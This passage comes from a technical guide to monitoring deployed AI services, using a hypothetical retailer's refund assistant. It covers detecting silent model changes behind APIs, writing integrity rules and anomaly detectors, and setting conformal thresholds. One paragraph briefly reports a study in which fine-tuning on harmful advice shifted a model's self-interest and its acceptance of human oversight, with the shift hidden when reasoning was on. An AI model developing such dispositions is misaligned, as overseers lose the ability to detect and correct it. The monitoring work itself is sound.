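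Much shorter answers can be enough to detect that the whole model has been replaced. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a fixed list of letters, numbers or colours, because models pick some options more often than others and the pattern differs between models. With five such prompts and 250 requests, they detected most substitutions among 16 models, for an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. The auditor needs access to the genuine model through a trusted source at least once, to record how often it picks each option.

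### Comparing the probabilities of the first token

Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone.

Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced in December 2025, sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output. It averages each candidate token's log-probability separately over the readings before and after a given time, then averages the absolute differences across the tokens. A permutation test checks whether the result exceeds the usual fluctuation. The prompt can be meaningless because fine-tuning or compression usually alters weights throughout the model, which slightly affects almost every answer.

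Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 modified versions of five open models, comparing ten readings from the original model with ten from the modified one. They report that it can detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Its overall AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a comparison of longer replies. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the method's advantage over the algebra test is much clearer in cost than in accuracy. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies. The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, so collecting ten readings after a change takes ten hours.

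All three methods had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by restricting how the weights can change. In one small model, a single step of it changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The main obstacle is limited access to log-probabilities. Of 710 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on that gateway, which makes each reading more expensive.

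### Prompts on which the model is undecided

A black-box API returns only text. At a temperature of zero, a model should always return its highest-scoring token, so a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied for the highest score.

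If two tokens' scores differ by *g*, and the others are far behind, the model chooses the leading one with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the tokens are tied, and an update opens a gap of 0.001. At a temperature of 1, the leader's probability rises from 50% to only 50.02%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.0001, it rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to alternate between two answers now always gives the same one.

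The February 2026 method uses this effect in three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times to record its usual mixture of answers.
3. At every check, send each one three times and compare the answers with that mixture.

A prompt with two perfectly tied tokens gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time, so one prompt would not be enough. The chance that all five prompts repeat their token this way is only about 0.1%.

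The method reached an AUROC of 0.90 on modified open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.87. The best earlier black-box method cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The search found border inputs on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78%). On two others, the API hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible. A real change may break the ties, and the operator may then have to search for new prompts.

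The four main methods therefore differ mostly in the access they need and the amount of text they consume:

| Method | Access needed | Size of one check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of one behaviour | Full answers, the original model's answers and a scoring program | Hundreds to thousands of prompts | Depends on the answers' length and the scorer |
| Text features | Full answers | 11,000 to 22,000 texts | About $14 to $75 per check |
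| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the first token | At least 10 one-token readings on each side | $0.14 a year at one request an hour |
| Border inputs | First token only, with control of the temperature | 15 one-token requests | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

The two annual figures assume GPT-4.1 prices. The figure for text features is an estimate based on the length of the texts that Dima and colleagues generated, at the same price of $12 per million output tokens.

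### Clear changes that do no harm

A tiny p-value shows that the answers have changed, but not that they have become worse. Log-probability tracking flagged one endpoint where the tokens' names changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours, compares the replies with a baseline and accumulates the evidence using a method that allows for repeated checks. It raised an alarm about one provider, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, nearly every reading triggered an alarm, although the same model was completely stable when its developer served it. Such an endpoint may always vary, in which case its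 alarms are weak evidence of any particular update.

The size of the statistical signal also does not reliably indicate what the operator changed. The same monitor detected a new model version or compressed weights at the next reading but needed 18 readings to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Miao and colleagues found that even minor configuration changes could make some unchanged models fail their test.

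An operator can reduce harmless alarms by requiring a minimum size of change. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months, they used something close to a control limit instead of p-values. Their test statistic had to exceed a fixed minimum and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. Two providers did not reply, and two declined to give details. The border-input method has slightly better confirmation from live services, where it found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice that the provider had substituted a different model.

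If a cheap hourly test detected a change in the refund assistant, it could trigger a second set of prompts with known correct answers, such as refund questions about each product category. The assistant's answers would show whether the change affects anything the retailer cares about.

### What the prompts do not cover

The answers can reveal a fault only if some prompt meets it. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests at random, the chance that *n* probes meet it at least once is

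1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose a routing fault affects 0.8% of requests, as in an incident covered in a later section. The operator would need to send about 373 probes, or ln(0.05)/ln(0.992), for a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once. The 15 requests of a border-input check would have only an 11% chance of hitting it.

Even if one of the 373 probes hits the fault, its odd answer may look like ordinary variation. If the assistant normally gets 4% of the test questions wrong, and the fault makes every affected answer wrong, the error rate rises to only about 4.8%. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 4,300 graded probes. This calculation assumes that each probe has an independent chance of hitting the fault. If the service keeps sending one account's requests to the same server, thousands of probes from that account may never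 reach the faulty server.

More probes do not help when the fault depends on content that no prompt contains. A set of English questions about shoes will not reveal that the assistant now invents a refund policy for Portuguese customers. Richter and colleagues warn that their audit is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears. First-token methods would also miss the change if a supplier made replies end sooner at busy times without altering how they begin.

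An operator can also miss a change by looking only at an overall score or by testing the model with different settings from those used in deployment. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although scores for self-interest and acceptance of human oversight did. One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. If a retailer tests a model with reasoning on and later disables it to save money, the test results may not show how the deployed model behaves.

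Fixed prompts also miss concept drift, such as the shortened return window, because the assistant's replies stay the same. The operator has to update the expected answers whenever the policy changes, and add prompts for new products and newly discovered faults. Keeping the old prompts as a separate set lets the operator still compare new readings with earlier ones.

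## Writing rules that inputs and outputs must satisfy

Rules, or integrity constraints, can check every live request and answer without labels, whereas fixed test prompts cover only the questions the operator thought to send.

### Hard and soft rules

A hard rule is one that no valid case breaks. If the assistant refunds £60 on a £45 order, something has gone wrong. Valid cases occasionally break a soft rule, so a violation only suggests an error. If a customer writes in Greek letters and the assistant replies in Latin ones, the assistant may have chosen the wrong language, or the customer may have asked for an answer in English.

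The retailer might start with six rules:

| What the rule covers | Rule | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every refund has an eight-digit order number, an amount and a currency | Hard |
| Range | The refund is between £1 and £500 | Soft, because a few orders cost more |
| Relation between fields | All refunds on an order add up to no more than the order total | Hard |
| Relation between request and reply | The reply is in the same script as the request | Soft, because some customers ask for another language |
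| Consistency across repeated requests | Two requests about the same order within an hour get the same decision | Soft, because the customer may have added information |
| Agreement with a second source | The return window in the reply matches the one in the policy database | Hard, if software can read the reply reliably |

A £400 refund on a £40 order passes the rule that limits the size of refunds but breaks the rule that a refund can't exceed the order total. Rules that compare two values are often stricter than rules that limit each value separately.

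Software can check the refund rules exactly, because the assistant sends the payment system an amount, a currency and an order number as separate fields. The return window is harder to check, because the software has to find it in the text of the reply. If the reply says "You bought these 45 days ago, and we accept returns for 30 days", a poorly written check may extract 45 days as the window and raise a false alarm.

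An operator can also be wrong about which rules are hard. For example, if staff sometimes add a £5 goodwill payment, a valid refund can exceed the order total, so a rule that caps refunds at that total has to exclude such payments. To find these exceptions, it helps to run each proposed hard rule on the reference period and inspect every violation. If *n* independent cases contain no violation, the true violation rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After one day of 100,000 requests without a violation, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about three a day.

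An assistant that can act through other software also needs rules about its actions and their order. For example, it must look up an order before refunding it, and it must never change a customer's bank details and pay a refund in the same conversation. If these rules are checked before each payment, a violation delays the payment instead of sending money to the wrong person.

### Rules that people write

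*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) adapts an old programming technique in which developers insert checks that report when a program reaches an impossible state. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means it found no problem. The score can be a yes or no, or a count, such as the number of vehicles that one sensor detected and another missed.

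Many assertions require something to stay the same. For these, the developer specifies how to recognise the same object or person in different outputs, which attributes should match, and the minimum time a state should last. The software then generates the checks. For the refund assistant, the developer would choose the order number as the identifier, the decision as the attribute and an hour as the minimum time, which gives the consistency rule in the table above.

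Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions for four tasks, none longer than 60 lines of code. For each assertion, they drew 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model's output was wrong:

| Assertion | Flagged cases in which the model was wrong |
|---|---|
| A face in a television news scene keeps the same identity, gender and hair colour | 100% |
| A heart-rhythm classification does not switch to another class and back within 30 seconds | 100% |
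| Three detected vehicles do not overlap heavily | 100% |
| A self-driving car's camera and laser sensor detect the same vehicles | 98% |
| A vehicle does not vanish from a video and return at once | 96% |
| A vehicle does not appear in a video only briefly | 88% |

With samples of 50 alarms, the 88% is compatible with a true precision of about 76% to 94%, and even 50 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true precision of 94%. The remaining alarms in the last two rows came from mistakes in matching vehicles between frames, a step performed by the check, not the model.

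These figures don't measure what share of all errors the assertions caught. They also come from models that made many errors. The researchers who supplied the television footage chose segments they knew to be problematic, and the video model scored only 34.4 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. Precision falls as errors become rarer, so the same assertions would be less precise on a better model.

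Assertions do not rely on the model's own confidence. In the video task, they found errors in which the model's confidence was at the 94th percentile of all its detections, so a monitor that looked only for uncertain outputs would have missed them. Violations can also help repair the model. When a car vanished for one frame, the software inferred its position from the neighbouring frames and used the result as a training label. Retraining on 1,000 video frames, 750 of which had triggered the assertion, raised the model's score from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels.

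Few teams seem to write such rules systematically. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups, and only two described explicit rules based on business knowledge. These rules covered inputs, such as requiring a customer's age to be between 0 and 120, and the predictions as a whole. For example, one team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive, and treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model.

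In five of the seven groups, at least some of the criteria for a correct output were known to people but not written down. One participant relied on colleagues to report outputs that looked odd: "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." The only team with an advanced monitoring platform was among these five. Some teams wanted to write down how the model should behave in particular scenarios, but found it hard to get this knowledge from colleagues and to decide which scenarios needed a rule.

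People within the same team also disagreed about what "correct" meant. Data scientists tended to accept a model if its predictions matched the true frequencies in the population, whereas business staff wanted it to trigger a certain number of actions. For the refund assistant, a data scientist might accept an escalation rate of 3% if 3% of requests really needed a person, but a manager whose team can handle 2,000 requests a day would reject that rate if it sent them more. The operator has to settle such disagreements before writing a rule.

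### Rules inferred from data

Software can propose rules by looking for regularities in past data. The simplest result is a schema, a list of the fields in a dataset with the values each one may take. For the refund assistant's log, schema inference would work roughly like this:

1. Go through the reference data and record each field's type, how often it is missing, and its range or list of values.
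2. Turn these observations into proposed rules, such as "currency is always present and is GBP or EUR".
3. Ask a person to review the proposals, and to remove those that are accidents of the sample.
4. Check new data against the schema, and have a person decide whether each violation reveals a fault or an outdated rule.

When the retailer opens in Portugal, the language code "pt" breaks the rule that lists the known languages. The reviewer adds the code to the list, and the alarms stop. If the currency field suddenly arrives empty, the reviewer keeps the rule and looks for the fault.

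Google runs a data validation system of this type inside TFX, its machine learning platform. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams used the system to check several petabytes of production data a day. It had to deal with data that often came without a schema, and with machine learning pipelines that keep running when their data take an unexpected form. The data a model receives in use may also differ from its training data, for example because two programs calculate the same field differently. Zinkevich and colleagues report that the system detected errors early and saved engineers' time, although this evidence comes from the company that built it.

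Automatic checks can still raise many false alarms. In a case study at a large technology company, the method described in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) had on average 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one.

#### Combinations of columns that barely vary

A schema that describes each column separately misses relations between columns. Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, look for sums and differences of numerical columns that hardly change from one record to the next. Their main example comes from airline data, with times in minutes:

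| Flight | Departure | Arrival | Duration | Arrival − departure − duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 2 | 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 3 | 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 4 | 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 5 | 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

In the first four flights, the individual columns vary widely, but the combination in the last column stays close to zero, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 3.6. Fariha and colleagues set the bounds four standard deviations from the average, here about −15 to 14. The fifth flight lands the next morning, so the calculation is off by a whole day and the result lies almost 400 standard deviations from the average.

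Fariha and colleagues trained a model to predict flight delays using only daytime flights. Its average error was more than four times as large for overnight flights. They argue that a model can come to depend on a coincidence in its training data, such as every flight landing on the day it departs, and become unreliable when that pattern no longer holds. A monitor that looks for rare values might flag a long daytime flight, which the model handles well, instead of an overnight one.

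To find the combinations, they use principal component analysis, a standard method that rewrites the columns as a set of uncorrelated combinations and measures how much each one varies. Analysts normally keep the combinations that vary most, because those summarise the data best, and discard the rest. Fariha and colleagues give the most weight to those that vary least, because a quantity that barely varies gives the narrowest bounds. For the refund assistant, the search might find that

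refund − price of returned items − postage + return fee ≈ 0

Software can then measure how badly a new record breaks the constraint. If the value lies a distance *d* outside the bounds and the standard deviation is *σ*, the violation score is

1 − e^(−*d*/*σ*)

A record inside the bounds scores 0, a record one standard deviation outside scores 0.63, and the overnight flight scores almost exactly 1. For a record with many constraints, the software takes a weighted average of the scores. Averaging these results over a day's records measures drift, again without labels or access to the model.

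The method finds only relations that add and subtract multiples of columns, so it would miss "total = quantity × price" unless someone first took logarithms or added the product as a column. It can learn separate bounds for each category, such as each country, but then it gives the maximum score to every record from a category missing from the reference data. If that data had no Portuguese customers, the first ones would all be scored as severe violations. A broken constraint may also be harmless if the model hardly uses the columns involved. Fariha and colleagues report that violations reliably indicate when to distrust linear models, but this does not establish the same for language models.

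Faults in the reference data are a problem here too. If the overnight flight had been among the five reference flights, the standard deviation would have risen from 3.6 to 575, and the bounds would have widened to about −2,588 and 2,012, so the constraint would have accepted overnight flights.

Even clean data produce some false alarms. If a combination is normally distributed, 0.006% of its values lie more than four standard deviations from the average, which is about six requests a day for each constraint on the refund assistant. Distributions with more extreme values produce more false alarms, so inferred constraints are best treated as soft until a person confirms them.

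### Rules generated from a developer's prompt edits

Language models mostly output text, which has few numerical columns to compare. In *SPADE*, Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) found another source of rules in the prompt's history. When a developer adds an instruction such as "do not mention the customer's ethnicity", the reason is often that outputs from an earlier version mentioned it. The model may still occasionally fail to follow the instruction, so the instruction can also be used to check its outputs.

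SPADE turns these edits into rules in four steps:

1. Compare each version of the prompt with the one before and list the sentences that the developer added or removed.
2. Have a language model (GPT-4 in the study) classify each edit, for example as an instruction about length, format or forbidden content, and suggest criteria for a good output.
3. Have the language model write a small program to test each criterion. Some programs count words or search for a phrase, while others put a yes-or-no question to a language model.
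4. Run all the programs on outputs that people have marked as good or bad, and select a set that catches enough bad outputs without flagging too many good ones.

If the retailer had added "never promise a delivery date for the money" to the assistant's prompt, SPADE might have generated a program that uses a language model to check whether the reply contains such a promise. Vague instructions worked less well. For "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote programs that only searched the reply for phrases such as "unrelated".

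The selection step is necessary because the second and third steps generate too many rules. Across nine applications, they produced 416, many of which were faulty or repeated one another. Using all of them flagged every good output, because in each application at least one rule failed on everything. The study therefore compared three ways of selecting rules, using about 75 labelled outputs for each application. The targets were to catch at least 60% of the bad outputs and flag at most 25% of the good ones:

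| Selection method | Rules kept | Bad outputs caught, on average | Good outputs flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rule that, by itself, flags at most 25% of good outputs | 235 | 99.7% | 32% |
| Keep the smallest set that meets both targets | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| Meet both targets, but drop as few rules as possible that could catch additional failures | 168 | 93% | 10% |

SPADE's main claim is that the third method keeps 14% fewer rules and causes 21% fewer false failures than the first. Both figures are differences in percentage points. On average, the third method kept 42% of the generated rules, compared with 56% for the first. It flagged 10% of good outputs, compared with 32%, a reduction of about two thirds. It also caught somewhat fewer bad outputs.

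SPADE uses GPT-4 to judge whether a rule is unnecessary because another rule catches the same failures. For example, a check that a reply contains a valid list with at least two items also catches every reply without a valid list, so a separate check for valid lists adds nothing. Shankar and colleagues reviewed these judgements and found that 82% were correct.

The researchers measured performance on the same labelled outputs they used to select the rules, so the rules may do worse on new outputs. They also had only about 40 good outputs per application, and a set of rules that flags none of 40 could still have a true false-failure rate as high as 7%. For most of the applications, they had ChatGPT invent the test inputs, and live traffic is likely to be more varied.

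A false-failure rate of 10% would also be far too high if every violation on the refund assistant raised an alarm, because it would produce almost 10,000 false alarms a day. The rate may be acceptable if a violation only makes the assistant try again. SPADE's study covered single-prompt applications, so it did not test rules for assistants that retrieve documents or act through several steps.

### How false alarms add up

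A correct hard rule raises no false alarms, so the retailer can have any number of them and act on every violation. Soft rules do raise false alarms, which add up as rules are added. If each of 40 soft rules misfires on 0.1% of requests, they raise 40 × 0.1% × 100,000 = 4,000 false flags a day. In SPADE's fashion application, which suggested outfits, each of 67 rules flagged at most a quarter of the good outputs, but together they flagged 88%.

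Monitoring how often each soft rule is broken is therefore usually better than investigating every violation. Each of the 40 rules normally has about 100 violations a day, which the operator can plot on a control chart with limits of roughly 70 and 130, or wider ones if the rate varies between days. Suppose a fault makes another 50 requests a day break the script rule. Only about one in 80 of all the flags would come from the new fault, so someone reading them could easily miss it, but a jump from 100 to 150 is easy to see on that rule's chart.

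A sudden fall in violations can also indicate a problem. If a soft rule that normally has 100 violations a day has none, the check has probably stopped working, perhaps because somebody renamed a field in the log. A broken check on a hard rule can't be detected this way, because hard rules normally have no violations. The operator can test these checks by regularly sending an invalid record through them and confirming that it raises an alarm.

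Rates can hide a single serious case, so the operator may also want people to review some individual violations. The operator can choose these by severity, such as the size of the refund, or select requests that break several soft rules. If the 40 rules misfired independently, about 3,900 normal requests a day would break at least one, but only 76 would break two or more, and about one would break three or more. In practice, more normal requests will break several rules, because an unusual but valid request tends to break related rules together.

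### Whether rules can find novel failures

A rule can catch failures nobody foresaw if it describes a result that should never occur, whatever the cause. For example, the rule that refunds must not exceed the order total would catch a misplaced decimal point, a confusion between currencies, a payment sent twice or a customer who tricked the assistant, even if the retailer had foreseen only one of these. A rule that describes a particular mistake, such as a check for the phrase "bereavement refund", catches only failures somebody has already thought of.

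The vehicle that vanishes from a video and returns is a similar case. Kang and colleagues note that such errors can result from noisy images, gaps in the training data, such as a lack of snow-covered cars, or the use of a model trained on photographs to analyse video. The assertion works the same way whatever the cause. Likewise, the script rule could reveal a fault in the software that serves the model. A later section covers an incident of this kind, in which stray foreign characters appeared in English replies.

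Inferred rules can detect more problems, because nobody has to think of the result either. The flight constraint came from data without overnight flights, yet it flagged them. However, this worked because overnight flights happened to break a relation among the recorded columns. If a strike had increased the delays, the times and durations could have remained consistent, and the constraint would then have detected nothing.

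Simple totals can also catch faults that nobody foresaw. One team told Leest and colleagues that it took a few months to notice that a filter in its data processing had excluded a quarter of the data. A rule comparing the number of records before and after each processing step would probably have revealed this on the first day. To write that rule, the team would only have needed to know that records should not disappear.

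Selecting rules only by their past performance can remove this benefit. In SPADE's email application, the smallest set that met the targets was a single rule, which checked whether the message encouraged the reader to contact the company. It caught all 55 known bad emails and flagged none of the 43 good ones. But it would have passed an email that included this encouragement and got the price wrong. The operator should keep some general rules that have never caught anything, provided they raise few false alarms.

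Rules still miss any failure whose result looks valid. For example, the assistant might start refusing refunds to customers who are entitled to them. No money leaves the company, the reply has the right format and language, and customers who ask twice get the same wrong answer, so the replies can pass all six rules in the first table. To catch this, the retailer would need a rule about the decision itself, such as checking it against a simple program that works out eligibility from the purchase date and product category. The program could judge only straightforward requests, but for those the check would catch both wrong refusals and invented promises, whatever their cause.

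## Training a detector to recognise unusual inputs

A learned detector infers from examples what valid cases have in common, whereas a person writing a rule has to know this already. The operator fits a model to normal cases from the reference period, and the model scores each new case higher the less it resembles them. Training needs no examples of failures, so the detector can detect a fault nobody foresaw, but only if the fault changes what the score measures.

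### Five ways to score a case

The detector needs each request as a list of numbers. These can be fields from the log, such as the order total, or features, which are numbers that a neural network calculates from the text on the way to its answer. Suppose the retailer has trained a small classifier to sort requests into returns, late deliveries and payment problems. (The next section covers detectors that use the language model's own internal features.)

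The simplest score measures the classifier's uncertainty. The classifier gives the three topics raw scores *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. The highest class probability is

max e^(*a*ᵢ) / (e^(*a*₁) + e^(*a*₂) + e^(*a*₃))

and the anomaly score is 1 minus this number. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of 94% and an anomaly score of 0.06. Raw scores of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 give 40% and 0.60. A request therefore counts as unusual if the classifier cannot decide between topics. Adding 10 to all three raw scores changes nothing, because only the differences between them matter. Two variants, MaxLogit (the highest raw score) and the energy score (based on the logarithm of the sum in the formula), do depend on the overall level.

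The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a request's features lie from the average of a class:

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *z* is the list of features, *μ* is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary, individually and together. The detector calculates *d* for each class and uses the smallest as the score, so a request scores high only if it differs from every class average in ways normal requests seldom do. If the features are uncorrelated, *d*² is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. For example, if two such features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a request that is 4 above average on the first and average on the second has *d* = 2. A request that is 2 above average on both has *d* = √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1, even though its ordinary distance from the average is smaller.

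The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new case to the *k*-th nearest reference case. A case counts as unusual if it has few close neighbours, so the score does not assume that each class forms a single cluster. If the reference values of one feature are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and *k* is 2, a new value of 2.5 scores 0.5 and a new value of 9 scores 6. With *k* = 1, the value of 9 would score only 1, because it is close to the one odd reference value, 10.

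An isolation forest separates cases with random cuts. It picks a field and a cut point between that field's lowest and highest values, splits the data there, and repeats this on each side until every case is alone. With refunds of £20, £25, £30, £35 and £400, the first cut isolates the £400 refund with a probability of 365/380, or 96%, whereas isolating the £30 refund takes at least two cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts, *h*, over many random trees and calculates the score

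2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *c* is the number of cuts an average case needs, about 10.2 in a sample of 256. A case isolated after four cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. High scores go to cases with extreme or rare values.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses each case into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. If *x* is the case and *x̂* the reconstruction, the score is the reconstruction error

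(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *x̂*₂)² + …

Suppose refunds are normally close to the order total, so the autoencoder has learned to store only the average of the two. It reconstructs a £38 refund on a £40 order as £39 and £39, a total squared error of 2, and a £400 refund on a £40 order as £220 and £220, an error of 64,800. A £900 refund on a £900 order has no error, however rare it is. Reconstruction error is therefore useful for finding broken relations between fields, much like the column constraints in the previous section, while an isolation forest is better at finding extreme values.

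### Turning a score into a threshold

None of these scores comes with a threshold. The conformal p-value, used earlier to show the effect of faults in the reference data, provides one for any score:

1. Set aside *n* normal cases that played no part in training the detector, and score them. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score the new case and calculate *p* = (1 + number of calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (*n* + 1).
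3. Raise an alarm if *p* is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate.

The method works because a new normal case is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. With 999 calibration cases, such a case's chance of being among the ten highest is 10/1,000, or 1%. If four calibration cases score at least as high as a new request, the request's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so an operator who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is correct even if the detector is poor, but a poor detector will catch few anomalies.

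Because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), the 0.0095% false-alarm rate calculated earlier for the refund assistant requires at least 10,526 calibration cases. At that size, the threshold is the highest calibration score, which depends heavily on chance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For any one set, the actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution if the scores are continuous. The refund assistant would average 9.5 false alarms a day, but one calibration set in 20 would produce more than 28 a day, and one in ten would produce no more than one.

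Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising the p-values, so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration cases, a p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.1% to about 0.46%. By the same formula, the refund assistant would need about 48,500 calibration cases for its smallest possible p-value to reach 0.0095%.

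The retailer handles that many requests in half a day, but people still need to check the highest-scoring ones, because unnoticed faults among them can make the threshold too high.

Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different requests rise and fall together. Bates and colleagues prove that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent p-values, raises too many false alarms if the operator uses it to combine a day's p-values into a single test of whether anything is wrong. For 100,000 requests and 10,526 calibration cases, their large-sample formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 31% instead of the intended 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure described earlier still keeps the false discovery rate within its limit, on average over calibration sets.

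### How drift breaks the guarantee

The equal chance of every rank depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new normal case were equally likely to arrive in any order. *ConfHit* (2026) states the same condition for conformal p-values in generative design. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but drift breaks exchangeability because later cases differ systematically from earlier ones.

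Suppose the scores of normal requests follow a normal distribution, so a false-alarm rate of 0.0095% puts the threshold 3.73 standard deviations above their average. Customers' wording then changes and raises every score by half a standard deviation. The threshold is now 3.23 standard deviations above the new average, and false alarms rise from 9.5 to 62 a day. If the scores fell by half a standard deviation instead, false alarms would drop to about one a day, but the detector would probably miss more faults.

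An operator can check for this without labels by plotting the share of requests with a p-value of 10% or less on a control chart. In this example, the share would rise from 10% to about 22%.

The arrival of Portuguese customers is a more extreme case. If the detector flagged all 1,000 of their daily requests, staff would have to handle a hundred times as many false alarms as planned.

Recalibrating on recent requests restores the false-alarm rate, but the recent data may include a slowly developing fault. *ConfHit* also cites extensions for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes. These methods typically give more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. This requires an estimate of how the mix has changed, and weighting cannot represent Portuguese customers if the calibration set contains none.

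### Uncertainty and distance are not the same as novelty

A correct false-alarm rate is of little use if the score does not separate anomalies from normal cases. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that scores from an ordinary classifier often can't separate them, because the classifier has only learned to tell its own classes apart. For example, a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane shares the features the network uses to tell them apart.

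Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with distances by training an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dog images from the normal ones with an AUROC of only 0.537, where chance is 0.5. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because training had not required it to distinguish the two.

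Li and colleagues then examined how much better a distance measure could perform on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and anomalous images, which an operator could not do for an unforeseen anomaly. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder anomalies from normal images. The researchers treat the remaining error as irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might have reduced it somewhat.

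Irrelevant features also made detection less accurate. When Li and colleagues calculated the Mahalanobis distance from only the most useful combinations of features, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those combinations required examples of the anomalies, and the best combinations for one kind of anomaly worsened detection of other kinds.

A classifier's uncertainty can be high for inputs that resemble its training data and low for unusual ones. Photographs containing several objects produce high uncertainty, even when they come from the same source as the training data, because the classifier could name any of the objects. The uncertainty scores separated such photographs from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as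 about ordinary photographs.

Across 14 image models and three sets of anomalies, detection using the highest class probability missed an average of 66.5% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detection using MaxLogit, the energy score or entropy missed over 60% in each case. Random guessing would miss 95% at the same false-alarm rate.

The results were worse for text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its usual test data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its uncertainty scores missed 95% to 96% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than guessing, and 83% to 88% of pairs built from questions and Wikipedia text. However, the caption pairs involved the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

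### Why the usual remedies fall short

Larger models learn more features, including some that happen to distinguish anomalies. Li and colleagues found that detection generally improved with model size, but only slowly for the hardest anomalies. Even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier trained on examples of the anomalies had an error of over 5%. The practical detectors did worse because they had no information about which features to use.

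Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of anomalies. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it improved detection of most unfamiliar classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes that were blurred, noisy or from another source. The equivalent for the refund assistant's topic classifier would be learning to reject strange requests but misclassifying more of the ordinary ones with spelling mistakes.

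Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, because they were more like porcupines than cups.

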